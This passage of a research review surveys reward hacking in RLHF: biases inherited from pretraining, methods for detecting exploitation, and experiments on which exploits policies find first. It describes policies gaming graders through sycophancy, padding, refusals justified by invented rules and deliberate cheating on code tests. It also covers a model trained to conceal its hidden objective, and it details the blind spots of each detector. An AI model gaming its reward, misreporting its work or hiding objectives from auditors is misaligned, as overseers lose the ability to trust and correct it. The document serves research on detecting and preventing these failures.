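The difference between "love" and "freedom" is odd because the two reward models learned from the same human comparisons. Reward models usually start as language models, so the difference might come from those. Christian, Thompson and colleagues tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (January 2026), using 54 versions of the question and two standard word lists from psychology. One list has agency words, about individual achievement (such as "success"), and the other has communion words, about relationships (such as "family"). Across the same ten reward models, those built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did.

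The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before any training on human preferences. To find the words that best separate two language models, the researchers scored each token by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the two models give it. The first factor keeps junk tokens from dominating. A token that goes from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9 but a final score of only 0.0000035, while one that goes from 10% to 40% has a log ratio of 1.4 and a score of 0.35. With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, "freedom" scored higher than "love" in all 21 pairings of different sizes.

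The strongest evidence comes from reward models trained for the study from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. About 100,000 comparisons from a different dataset removed most of it. But a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons, and a large gap remained between two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000. That may be because those two used a method that deliberately preserves part of the base model.

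The question has no right answer, so a reward model that prefers freedom to love isn't making a mistake in itself. A language model can exploit this preference if answers earn extra reward for stressing independence even when that doesn't help the user. An audit of only the preference data, like UNMASK's audit of RewardBench 2, would miss this kind of bias because the bias doesn't come from the comparisons.

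Biases inherited from the base model also complicate Malik and colleagues' finding that PPO works best when the reward model and the policy come from the same family. A policy built on Llama already tends to use the words that a Llama-based reward model overvalues, so the bias probably affects the reward for many of its outputs from the first step of training.

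## Detecting exploitation during and after training

Once training starts, developers can read the policy's answers and measure how often a pattern appears in them, which they can't do in a static audit. But the reward rises whether the answers are getting better or the policy is exploiting an error in the reward model. To tell the difference, developers need evidence from another scorer, the reward model's internal activations, the trained policy itself or the logs of the training run.

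### A second scorer

The simplest check is to have a better judge grade a sample of the answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Claude costs about 20 times as much, so it is affordable for occasional checks but not for scoring every training answer.

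On the medical questions, both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 points to as much as 44. On the science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak. The reward on the training questions did not reveal these declines, and it averaged 98% late in the medical run.

Yang and colleagues treat divergence between Claude's and GPT-4o-mini's score curves as the warning sign, and deliberately draw no conclusion from the size of the gap. If Claude were simply a stricter grader, its scores would be lower throughout, but they wouldn't fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose. This reasoning fails if Claude's errors change as the policy changes, so the team also examined the criteria that only GPT-4o-mini marked as met. These suggested that the policy was using template-like shortcuts.

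This check misses any exploit that raises both scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues describe a policy that invented rules to justify its refusals, and its score from the gold judge kept rising too. Human ratings can fail in the same way. In a study by Wen and colleagues, raters approved more answers although correctness had barely changed.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

Developers can also train several reward models and watch for disagreement between them. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied how much reward models differ. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size.

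The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest reward models for summarisation averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining chose a different best answer from the same 16 more than half the time. When one model ranked an answer highest, models that shared its pretraining tended to overrate it too, while the others scored it much lower. Reinforcement learning made the models disagree more, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Growing disagreement therefore suggests that the policy is producing text whose score is no longer determined by the human comparisons.

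Training can penalize disagreement within an ensemble of reward models by subtracting the standard deviation of their scores from the average. Suppose five reward models score an off-topic answer 3, 0, −1, −1 and −1. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1.5, so the answer gets −1.5 despite the one high score. If all five score a bad answer 2, the standard deviation is zero and the answer still gets 2.

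Ensembles of reward models performed better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members differed in pretraining performed better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But no ensemble eliminated exploitation. Summaries became too short when training rewarded factual accuracy and too long when it rewarded general quality. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, all the reward models in an ensemble gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question.

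Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out why disagreement can be misleading. Suppose $J$ graders each make errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$. Then

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right), \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho).$$

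With five graders, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and independent errors, the average error has a variance of 0.2 and the expected disagreement is 0.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance rises to 0.84 and the expected disagreement falls to 0.16. The second ensemble is much easier to exploit, even though its members agree more. Adding graders to it hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would leave a variance of 0.8.

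Scores alone provably can't reveal an error that all the graders share. If every grader overrates flattering answers by one point, the scores are the same as if those answers really were one point better. Finding the error requires outside evidence, such as from a verifier or a careful human check, or a further assumption. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training against an ensemble with a shared bias leads towards the policy that is best according to the biased average.

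Researchers can detect some errors that models share without knowing which claims are true. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) pairs each claim with its opposite. If two models each accept both claims, they share at least one error, because the claims can't both be true. Most pairs of models in the study shared some errors of this kind. The test misses consistent errors, where both models accept a falsehood and reject its opposite.

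### Outliers in the reward model's activations

A reward model reduces an answer to a single score, so its activations may hold useful evidence that the score omits. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a reward model called InfoRM that is meant to ignore features irrelevant to human preferences. They found that exploits produced outliers in its activations, far from the activations for answers the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. In an ordinary reward model, the outliers were more scattered and didn't reliably correspond to exploits.

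InfoRM has an information bottleneck, which limits how much detail about an answer can reach the final score. The network turns each input $X$ into a compact representation $S$ and uses $S$ to predict the human choice $Y$. Training maximises

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The network gains by keeping information that predicts the human choice and loses by keeping anything else. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the balance between the two.

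To detect exploitation, the researchers collect representations of answers from the starting policy and compute their average $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. They then measure how far each new answer's representation $s$ lies from that average, using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)}$$

This distance accounts for the usual spread in each direction. Suppose the representation has two uncorrelated dimensions, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A shift of 0.5 in the first dimension is half a standard deviation and gives $D^2 = 0.25$. The same shift in the second dimension is five standard deviations and gives $D^2 = 25$. If the original representations are normally distributed, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which in two dimensions exceeds 9.2 only 1% of the time. The method flags answers with $p < 0.01$, so it would flag the second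 shift but not the first. The share of flagged answers measures how severe the exploitation is.

Miao and colleagues tested this with four language models and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled answers as exploits if they were overcautious, off target, wordy or repetitive, and these answers lay much further from the average than the rest. As a policy trained against an ordinary reward model, the share of flagged answers stayed low at first and later rose sharply, which suggests that developers could use this share to decide when to stop training.

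The validation covers only the kinds of exploit on GPT-4's list. The false-alarm rate may exceed 1% because the researchers filtered out extreme starting representations to make the rest roughly normally distributed. More fundamentally, the method detects unusual changes in answers without measuring their quality, so it could flag an unusually good answer. It would probably miss a bad habit that was already common in the starting policy. If labelers chose confident but wrong answers, the bottleneck would keep confidence as useful information.

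### A hacker and an auditor

The activations can also be used to train a detector on exploits that a second model finds. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model called the Hacker to score highly on a fixed reward model. A small classifier called the Auditor uses the reward model's activations to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor flags its answers, so it has to find exploits that the Auditor doesn't yet recognise. The Auditor is then trained on those exploits. A KL penalty keeps the Hacker's text plausible.

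Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good, so the researchers need a way to pick out the suspicious ones. For each prompt, they start from a human comparison and find the direction in the activations that leads from the rejected answer to the preferred one. They then compute

$$S = (1 - C)\,G.$$

$C$ measures how closely the Hacker's answer follows that direction, with 1 meaning a perfect match. $G$ is how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0, the rejected answer 1.0 and the Hacker's answer 4.0, so that $G = 2$. If $C = 0.9$, the suspicion score is 0.2, because the Hacker's answer looks like a better version of what people liked. If $C = 0.1$, the suspicion score is 1.8.

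The researchers tested the Auditor on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The reward model gave the two groups almost the same average score, 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4, judging from the text, gave them 0.78 and 0.34, and the Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. The activations therefore contained evidence of exploitation that the final score did not reflect.

During training, the reward for each answer is multiplied by the square or cube of the Auditor's probability, depending on the task, with no single cut-off. With squaring, an answer with a probability of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, while one with 0.21 keeps about 4%. A Llama-3.1-8B policy gave in 67.6% of the time after ordinary training when users disagreed with correct answers. An ensemble of reward models reduced this to 49.8% and the Auditor to 36.4%, close to the 34.1% from before reinforcement learning.

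Exploits also carried over between tasks. When a Hacker trained only on cheating at code tests, its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%. The defence transferred as well. The table shows how policies behaved when the Auditor was trained on one kind of exploit or on all of them.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Average answer length | Cheating on code tests |
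|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 tokens | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 tokens | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 tokens | 51.6% |
| Code | 54.8% | 246 tokens | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 tokens | 21.4% |

Detection transfers convincingly between sycophancy and length. An Auditor trained on either exploit ranked examples of the other as more suspicious than genuine answers about 75–77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Transfer to or from code was only 55–62%, so it is surprising that the code Auditor reduced sycophancy by almost 18 points. The drop may come partly from multiplying rewards by a number below 1, which weakens optimisation in general. In the main experiment, an ordinary KL penalty reduced sycophancy in the same base model to 57.6%, nearly as low as the code Auditor did.

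Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the Auditor can miss exploits that follow the direction of human preference or come from faults in the preference data. If labelers reward a confident mistake, a more confident mistake may look like a better answer. The method also requires a fixed reward model and access to its activations.

### Reconstructing what a policy learned to pursue

Outsiders can often sample from a model but seldom see the reward model used to train it. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that infers a reward from the policy instead. Like DPO, the method inverts the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which gives a reward that would explain how the policy changed during training.

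The researchers sample one answer from the trained policy and four from the starting policy for the same prompt. A new network then learns to identify the trained policy's answer, using

$$P(\text{answer } i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}.$$

After enough examples, $R$ gives high scores to whatever distinguishes the trained policy's answers. This step needs no human labels. In tests on policies trained against five known reward models, the reconstructed rewards ranked answers much as the originals did, with correlations of 0.81–0.89. New policies trained on the reconstructed rewards won 46–49% of comparisons with the original policies, close to an even split.

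The researchers use a sparse autoencoder to find out what the reconstructed reward responds to. This network rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each active feature raises or lowers the score, so every answer's score can be broken down by feature.

The last stage requires about 100–500 examples of known exploits. The method flags a feature as suspect if it raises the reward on these examples and its average contribution is more than two standard deviations above normal. Suppose a feature for repeating the question normally adds 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but adds 0.5 on the exploits. That is three standard deviations above normal, so the method flags it. A feature for relevant content might add 2.3 points on the exploits, but if it normally adds 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, it is only 0.6 standard deviations above normal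 and the method does not flag it.

For a policy that exploited length, the method selected 22 features, which the researchers grouped into verbose elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and list-like padding. For an overcautious policy, it selected 19, covering refusal templates, hedging and safety phrases. Ranking answers by the total contribution of the selected features placed an exploit above an ordinary answer 86–91% of the time across three tests, compared with 68–72% for the original reward and 58–79% for simple rules such as a length check.

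Beigi and colleagues say that the method needs labelled exploits, which limits its use on unanticipated ones. The reconstruction can also miss bad behaviour that the starting policy already had, because it doesn't help distinguish the two policies. A rare exploit might never appear in the sampled answers. Many different rewards can produce the same policy, so a suspicious feature describes a change in behaviour but doesn't prove that the original reward model has the corresponding flaw.

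### The auditing game

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues challenged teams of auditors to discover a language model's hidden objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model had learned of 52 invented biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher if they include chocolate, even where it makes no sense, and rating JavaScript lower if it contains semicolons. The model's hidden tendency was to exploit these biases, and further training taught it to conceal them. Not every team succeeded, even after tens of researcher-hours.

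Each bias is easy to test for once somebody has identified it. An auditor who suspects that the model adds chocolate to recipes too often can ask for twenty recipes and count how many include it. An auditor without that suspicion might talk to the model for days without asking for a recipe, and would have little reason to question chocolate in a cake.

Kocher and colleagues look for clues about a model's extra training without having to guess what to ask it. They run the model and its original version on the same ordinary web text, typically the first 30 tokens of 1,000 documents. At each position, they list the 100 tokens whose scores have risen most since the original version, then count how often each token is listed. A token listed often across unrelated documents suggests a topic that featured in the extra training.

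The top tokens on an open-source copy of the auditing-game model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, included "chocolate", "Kotlin", "decimal" and the names of several chemical elements. Each matches one of the 52 biases, and together the tokens indicated at least a third of them. Variants of "AI" ranked highest, which hinted at the biases' common theme. Colour words also appeared when the text was Spanish or multilingual, matching a bias that applies only to answers in Spanish.

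Comparing token scores from two versions of the model would give an audit a useful head start, but Kocher and colleagues already knew the 52 biases when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who saw only "decimal" would still have to work out that the model believes reward models give higher scores to numbers with a decimal place. The method can also miss biases that the chosen text doesn't activate or that no single token suggests, and many commercial services don't provide the token scores it needs.

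### Warning signs before the behaviour

Some exploits may be detectable before they become common. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models against incomplete tests that the models could exploit. At regular checkpoints, they showed the model the same program and asked whether it was correct, whether it would pass the tests and how it might pass despite being wrong. Two LLM judges rated the replies from 0 to 5.

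In the main experiment, the model first became better at judging correctness, then at predicting the tests, and then at reasoning about loopholes. All three scores rose before cheating became frequent, and high scores predicted later cheating even at checkpoints with little visible cheating. The share of programs that passed the full tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. In a late example, the model recognised that it hadn't solved the problem and reasoned, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit."

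This is probably a better warning sign for deliberate exploitation than for habits reinforced by training. A policy that pads its answers because padding was rewarded may not represent what the reward model accepts. The experiments also used code tests with clear right answers, so it isn't yet known whether the same signs precede exploitation of a reward model trained on human preferences.

### Dating the onset with planted biases

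It is hard to measure how quickly a method detects exploitation when nobody knows when the exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by planting the bias themselves. In their environment, CHERRL, the reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b,$$

where $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is an LLM judge's ordinary score and $b$ is 1 if another judge detects the planted feature and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 0.5. The features were certain words, a friendly tone with blessing phrases, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed format. The "unbiased" judge can have biases of its own, but the researchers know exactly which bonus they added.

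The researchers date the onset of exploitation to the first step where two measurements both exceed their thresholds. These are the average difference between the biased and unbiased scores, and the share of top-scoring answers that contain the feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, ranging from 0.08 to 0.12 for the difference and from 15% to 30% for the share, and used the step that came up most often. Each bonus is worth 0.5, so an average difference of 0.10 means that about a fifth of all answers receive it.

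Qwen3-4B trained on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, with one bias at a time. It exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The table gives when exploitation began for each, and an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

| Dataset and bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds |
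|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| VerInstruct, words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| HealthBench, words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |

Wang and colleagues call a bias discoverable if the policy finds it early. Within each dataset, biases with a higher odds ratio had an earlier onset. This is probably because training reinforces everything in a successful answer, so a feature that accompanies good work becomes more common, which raises its exposure, even before its own bonus matters much. But six runs are too few to separate this effect from how common each feature was at the start, and the researchers think the other two biases went unexploited because their features were rare.

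A bias is exploitable if the policy amplifies it quickly after finding it. This seems to depend on how easily the policy can produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B used the required words every time, the right tone 98.7% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but it managed the format only 66% of the time. The format bias also spread much more slowly than the others, and increasing the bonus $\alpha$ didn't speed it up. Its share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% whether $\alpha$ was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. Self-praise was hard to discover but easy to exploit, so a developer might see nothing for 450 steps and then have little time to react.

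The exploits also left the model with lower HealthBench scores than ordinary training did. Ordinary training raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the bonuses for words and tone raised it only to 44.4 and 43.2, respectively, and training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, only the self-praise run would count as reward hacking on this measure, because the other two policies still scored higher than the starting model.

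### An agent that reads the logs

Because the researchers know when each exploit began, they can test detectors fairly. Their own detector is a language model agent that reads the training logs, which contain the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut that may explain the change, and measures how common the shortcut is at different steps. It then narrows down when the shortcut began and reports that step with supporting evidence, or raises no alarm if the evidence supports no explanation.

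The best version found exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of when it occurred were off by 20 steps on average. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also found it in every run, but its estimates were off by 33 to 70 steps on average, depending on the model behind it. A simpler monitor, which read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 fixed steps without comparing them, missed exploitation in three of the six runs, and showing it the scores as well didn't help.

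Comparison over time matters because a shortcut can look harmless in a single answer. For example, a closing statement that the response meets every requirement isn't alarming until it appears in most responses. Because the agent relies on change, it could miss an exploit that was common from the first step, or one that resembles a real improvement. Each of the six runs in this comparison contained a single planted bias that the policy went on to exploit, so the results don't measure false alarms or how well the agent detects several overlapping exploits.

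### What each method has to know in advance

These methods differ in how much an auditor must already suspect. OpenAI's goblin audit, for example, depended on a list of words. Most of the newer methods don't require the auditor to name a feature, but each has some other requirement.

| Method | Needs a named feature? | What it needs | What would probably escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblin audit | Yes | A list of suspicious words | Anything not on the list |
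| Second scorer | No | A scorer with different errors | Errors that both scorers share |
| Ensemble disagreement | No | Reward models with different errors | Errors that all members share |
| InfoRM outliers | No | A special reward model and answers from the starting policy | Exploits that resemble the starting policy's answers |
| Hacker and Auditor | No, but code exploits need their own training | A fixed reward model's activations | Faults in the human preferences themselves |
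| IR³ | Not by name, but it needs examples | 100–500 known exploits and both policies | Kinds of exploit with no examples |
| Diff Mining | No | Token scores from both models | Biases that the chosen text doesn't activate |
| Questions about the grader | No | A known grader and sample solutions | Habits learned without reasoning about the grader |
| Log-reading agent | No | Answers and scores from throughout training | Exploits present from the start |

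Methods that can detect exploitation without being told what to look for often don't identify the exploit. InfoRM can flag an answer without showing why, and a falling score from a second judge doesn't reveal which habit caused it. The log-reading agent does better because it has to describe a specific shortcut and measure it. Developers can test a suspected shortcut with counterfactual edits, but they still have to decide whether the feature makes the answers better, which requires a standard of quality that doesn't share the reward model's mistakes.

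## Does exploitation concentrate in readable text?

Most of the exploits that researchers have described are readable, such as padding, flattery and invented rules. The claim that exploitation happens mostly in readable text could mean that most documented exploits are readable, that policies in training mostly find readable exploits, or that most of a reward model's errors are in readable text. One of these can be true while another is false. For example, a reward model could overrate endless kinds of gibberish while the policies trained against it never write any.

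The claim about documented exploits is very probably true, though nobody seems to have counted them carefully. There is good reason to expect policies to find mostly readable exploits, but at least one experiment found the opposite. The claim about errors has little support, and it is almost certainly false if it refers to the number of misjudged texts.

### What researchers have documented

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* ends its review of earlier work by saying that reward hacking operates mainly "within the semantic space". The review cites three papers on length and three on sycophancy and persuasive falsehoods. The remark summarises what those papers studied and isn't a measurement of how often policies exploit readable and unreadable patterns.

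A table in the same paper sorts 11 earlier papers on attacks against reward models and LLM judges by whether the attack text is readable. Ten used readable text. The exception, by Zheng and colleagues, used structured gibberish to disrupt a judge's template, which let even trivial models score highly. But several of the ten papers tested patterns that researchers had written by hand, so the count is weak evidence of what a policy would find in training.

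The table also omits *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which the paper discusses in its text. The paper groups it with other studies whose attack patterns were typically designed by hand, but in Huang and colleagues' experiments, the policy discovered its two main exploits, lone symbols and gibberish, by itself during training.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues call exploiting superficial features such as wordiness and flattery the most common form of reward hacking, but they don't give a count either.

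How researchers look for exploits also affects what they find. Many audits start from a feature that somebody can name. Fein and colleagues, for example, measured length, sycophancy, overconfidence, answer order and a preference for particular models' styles. Methods that discover biases automatically have a similar limit. Earlier ones rely on predefined attributes or on hypotheses from a language model, according to He and colleagues. When Ravuru and Srivastava found no shortcuts among prompts with precise instructions, they couldn't tell whether none existed or their simple code patterns couldn't express them. All these methods would probably miss gibberish optimised for high reward.

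Published cases may also be unrepresentative. A developer whose training run ends in gibberish will quickly notice, change the settings and start again, and has little reason to publish the failure. Zhao and colleagues did publish a collapsed run, but there is no way to tell how many others went unreported. Readable exploits can also go unreported, because people may not recognise them as exploits. Flattery got through OpenAI's checks and reached ChatGPT users, whereas gibberish would have been caught. The true proportion of readable exploits could therefore be higher or lower than the published one.

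### Why policies should find readable exploits first

Reinforcement learning can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) use this to predict which exploit a policy will find first. They calculate a pattern's exposure by multiplying its propensity (how often the starting policy produces it) by its acceptance rate (how often the judge marks it as correct). Multiplying exposure by the number of responses in a training step gives the expected number of rewarded examples per step.

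Suppose a training step has 256 responses. A pattern that appears in 2% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.6). A pattern that appears in 1% of them and that the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded only about 2.3 times. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the second would look like the bigger weakness in an audit of the judge alone.

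This favours readable exploits because language models mostly write readable text. The advantage could be even larger with a reward model trained on human feedback, which scores every answer instead of accepting or rejecting it. In the formula from Shang and colleagues, the push on an answer is its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. If half of a policy's answers are longer than usual and gain 0.1 points for it, the product is 0.05. The best gibberish in the token-mapping experiment beat GPT-5's answers by about 26 points. If a policy wrote it once in a million answers, the product would be 0.000026, so the bonus for length would have about 1,900 times as much influence at the start of training.

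### Testing the prediction with planted patterns

Lyu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems with whole-number answers. The only reward came from an LLM judge that compared each response with a reference answer. They studied 14 kinds of degenerate answer, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. Twelve consist mainly of words, such as a bare claim that the answer is correct or a fake system message. The other two are lone symbols, such as "{", and random characters.

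The policy almost never gave such answers naturally. The researchers sampled eight responses to each of 21,845 problems, and only 19 of the 174,760 responses fitted any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the policy would have earned fewer than 0.03 rewards per step from them. In the main runs, every pattern that a policy exploited first had at least about 70 times that exposure. In a separate check, an unseeded policy produced only five degenerate answers in 76,800 training samples and did not learn to exploit the judge.

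This figure shows that the policy nearly always attempted the problem. It doesn't show that unreadable answers are rarer than readable ones, because the 19 responses include readable ones. It also leaves out exploits that resemble ordinary answers, such as padding, and these are likely to be much more common.

The researchers planted the patterns in the policy to make exploitation possible within 300 training steps. They took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some with degenerate ones and fine-tuned the policy on the result. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared at each percentage once. This separated the policy's propensity to produce a pattern from the pattern's acceptance rate, which depends only on the judge.

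Before each run, the researchers estimated every pattern's propensity from 4,000 samples and its acceptance rate from 471 problems. They then trained policies against seven judges in 36 main runs, including three without planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

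Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure (propensity multiplied by acceptance rate) came first. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate came first in six of these runs, and the pattern with the highest propensity came first in two. In five, the pattern that came first had neither the highest propensity nor the highest acceptance rate, so it could be identified only by its exposure.

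The acceptance rate alone predicted which patterns would be exploited almost as well as exposure did. In the 24 runs with the four core judges, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the acceptance rate and 84.7% for propensity. The gap between exposure and the acceptance rate may be small partly because the planted doses differed by a factor of only about 13, while natural propensities can differ by many orders of magnitude. Propensity should matter much more when the differences are that large.

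In six further runs, the researchers made the test harder by planting only two patterns at a time, in a combined 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure would give a different prediction from acceptance rate or propensity. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit, and roughly when it would start, in all six runs. In four other runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule, as a developer might after an audit. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of these runs, while acceptance rate did so in none.

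For one pair of exploits, the researchers planted "{" in 2% of the examples and "Thought process:" in 1%. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accepted "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time. In both runs with this pair, the policy exploited the meaningless "{" first. The policy therefore tends to exploit what it already writes more often, and readable text is favoured only because it is usually more common.

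Starting exposure predicts which exploit comes first, but not which one lasts. By the end of both runs, "Thought process:" had replaced "{". Once most responses in a group use the same exploit, the group's average reward approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, so a pattern that the judge accepts more often still earns above-average reward and can spread.

### Why difficult prompts matter

Policies exploited the judge only on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. They did so in 12 of the 21 runs with planted patterns on hard problems, and in none of the 12 such runs on easy problems, which the starting policy had solved five to seven times in eight. Some patterns on easy problems had exposures up to 9.4, well above the level that led to exploitation on hard ones.

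The difference follows from GRPO, which rewards an answer for beating the others in its group. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer gets a push of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones. The formula gives a push of about 1.87 for hard problems and 0.70 for easy ones. An exploit also gains only if it beats the average. If a judge accepts it 60% of the time, it does much better than a typical answer to a hard problem but slightly worse than a typical answer to an easy one. Training then tends to make the exploit more common on hard problems and less common on easy ones.

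A policy may therefore come to use an exploit when honest attempts usually fail, even if it rarely writes the exploit at first. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because the hard and easy problems came from partly different sources.

### How far the result extends

These experiments strongly support exposure as a predictor, but only in a narrow setting. They used one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics problems and 14 known patterns. In the main runs, planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data. A larger policy might find exploits outside the 14, and Lyu and colleagues' detectors could miss them.

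The judges also had reference answers and returned a yes or no, whereas a reward model trained on human comparisons has no reference answer and gives partial credit for many features at once. Exposure should still matter, since a policy can't be rewarded for text it never writes. In the CHERRL experiments, policies failed to exploit two planted biases whose features they rarely produced, which fits this explanation. But nobody has yet run the equivalent test on reward models trained on human feedback, measuring the exposure of both readable and unreadable patterns beforehand.

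### What policies found without planted patterns

Planting patterns shows how propensity affects exploitation, but not which exploits policies find naturally. The most useful evidence on that question comes from training runs in which researchers discovered the exploit afterwards. The results of three studies of LLM judges differ.

| Study | Policy | KL penalty | What the policy learned to write |
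|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | A refusal justified by an invented rule |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | A heading or sentence that introduces a solution |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base model | None | A lone symbol or long gibberish |

On one set of general reasoning questions, the judge in Zhao and colleagues' run accepted the readable answer "Thought process:" 68.3% of the time and a lone colon 66.7% of the time. Yet the policy settled on readable openings, and the researchers found the weakness for punctuation only by testing the judge separately. Exposure would explain this if the policy often began its answers with a heading and almost never gave a colon as its whole answer.

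Huang and colleagues' experiment is the main counterexample. They checked answers with a rule-based checker first and sent those it rejected to an LLM judge they had fine-tuned to recognise correct answers in unusual formats. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's rating of the same policy fell. Most of the exploits were a single character, such as "{", or long stretches of meaningless text.

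Acceptance rates alone don't explain this choice. In later tests, the judge accepted confident claims that an answer was correct 35.0% of the time, compared with 29.5% for lone symbols and 10.6% for gibberish. The starting policy may have produced symbols and gibberish more often than such claims. It was a base model, not trained to follow instructions, and could write up to 8,192 tokens per answer. This is only a guess, because Huang and colleagues didn't measure how often the starting policy produced each kind of answer.

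The size of the run may also have mattered. Each step used 8,192 responses, 32 times as many as in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. At the same natural rate of 19 in 174,760, the policy would have produced about 400 degenerate answers in the first 450 steps. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, policies collected between 234 and 804 rewarded examples of a pattern before it counted as exploited. The comparison is rough because the policies differed and the judge would not have accepted every example. Lyu and colleagues also kept the batch size fixed, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of rewarded examples from the effect of their share of the batch. Still, an exploit that looks too rare to matter in a small experiment could appear many times in a large one.

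The choice of judge also mattered. Huang and colleagues trained another policy with the original judge, before fine-tuning, and that policy did not exploit the judge, even though the judge also accepted many symbols and much gibberish. They suspected the policy was too weak to find the flaws. Lyu and colleagues' measurements suggest a simpler explanation: the original judge accepted the exact string "{" on 13% of problems, compared with 63% for the fine-tuned judge. Averaging over many kinds of symbol had hidden most of that difference.

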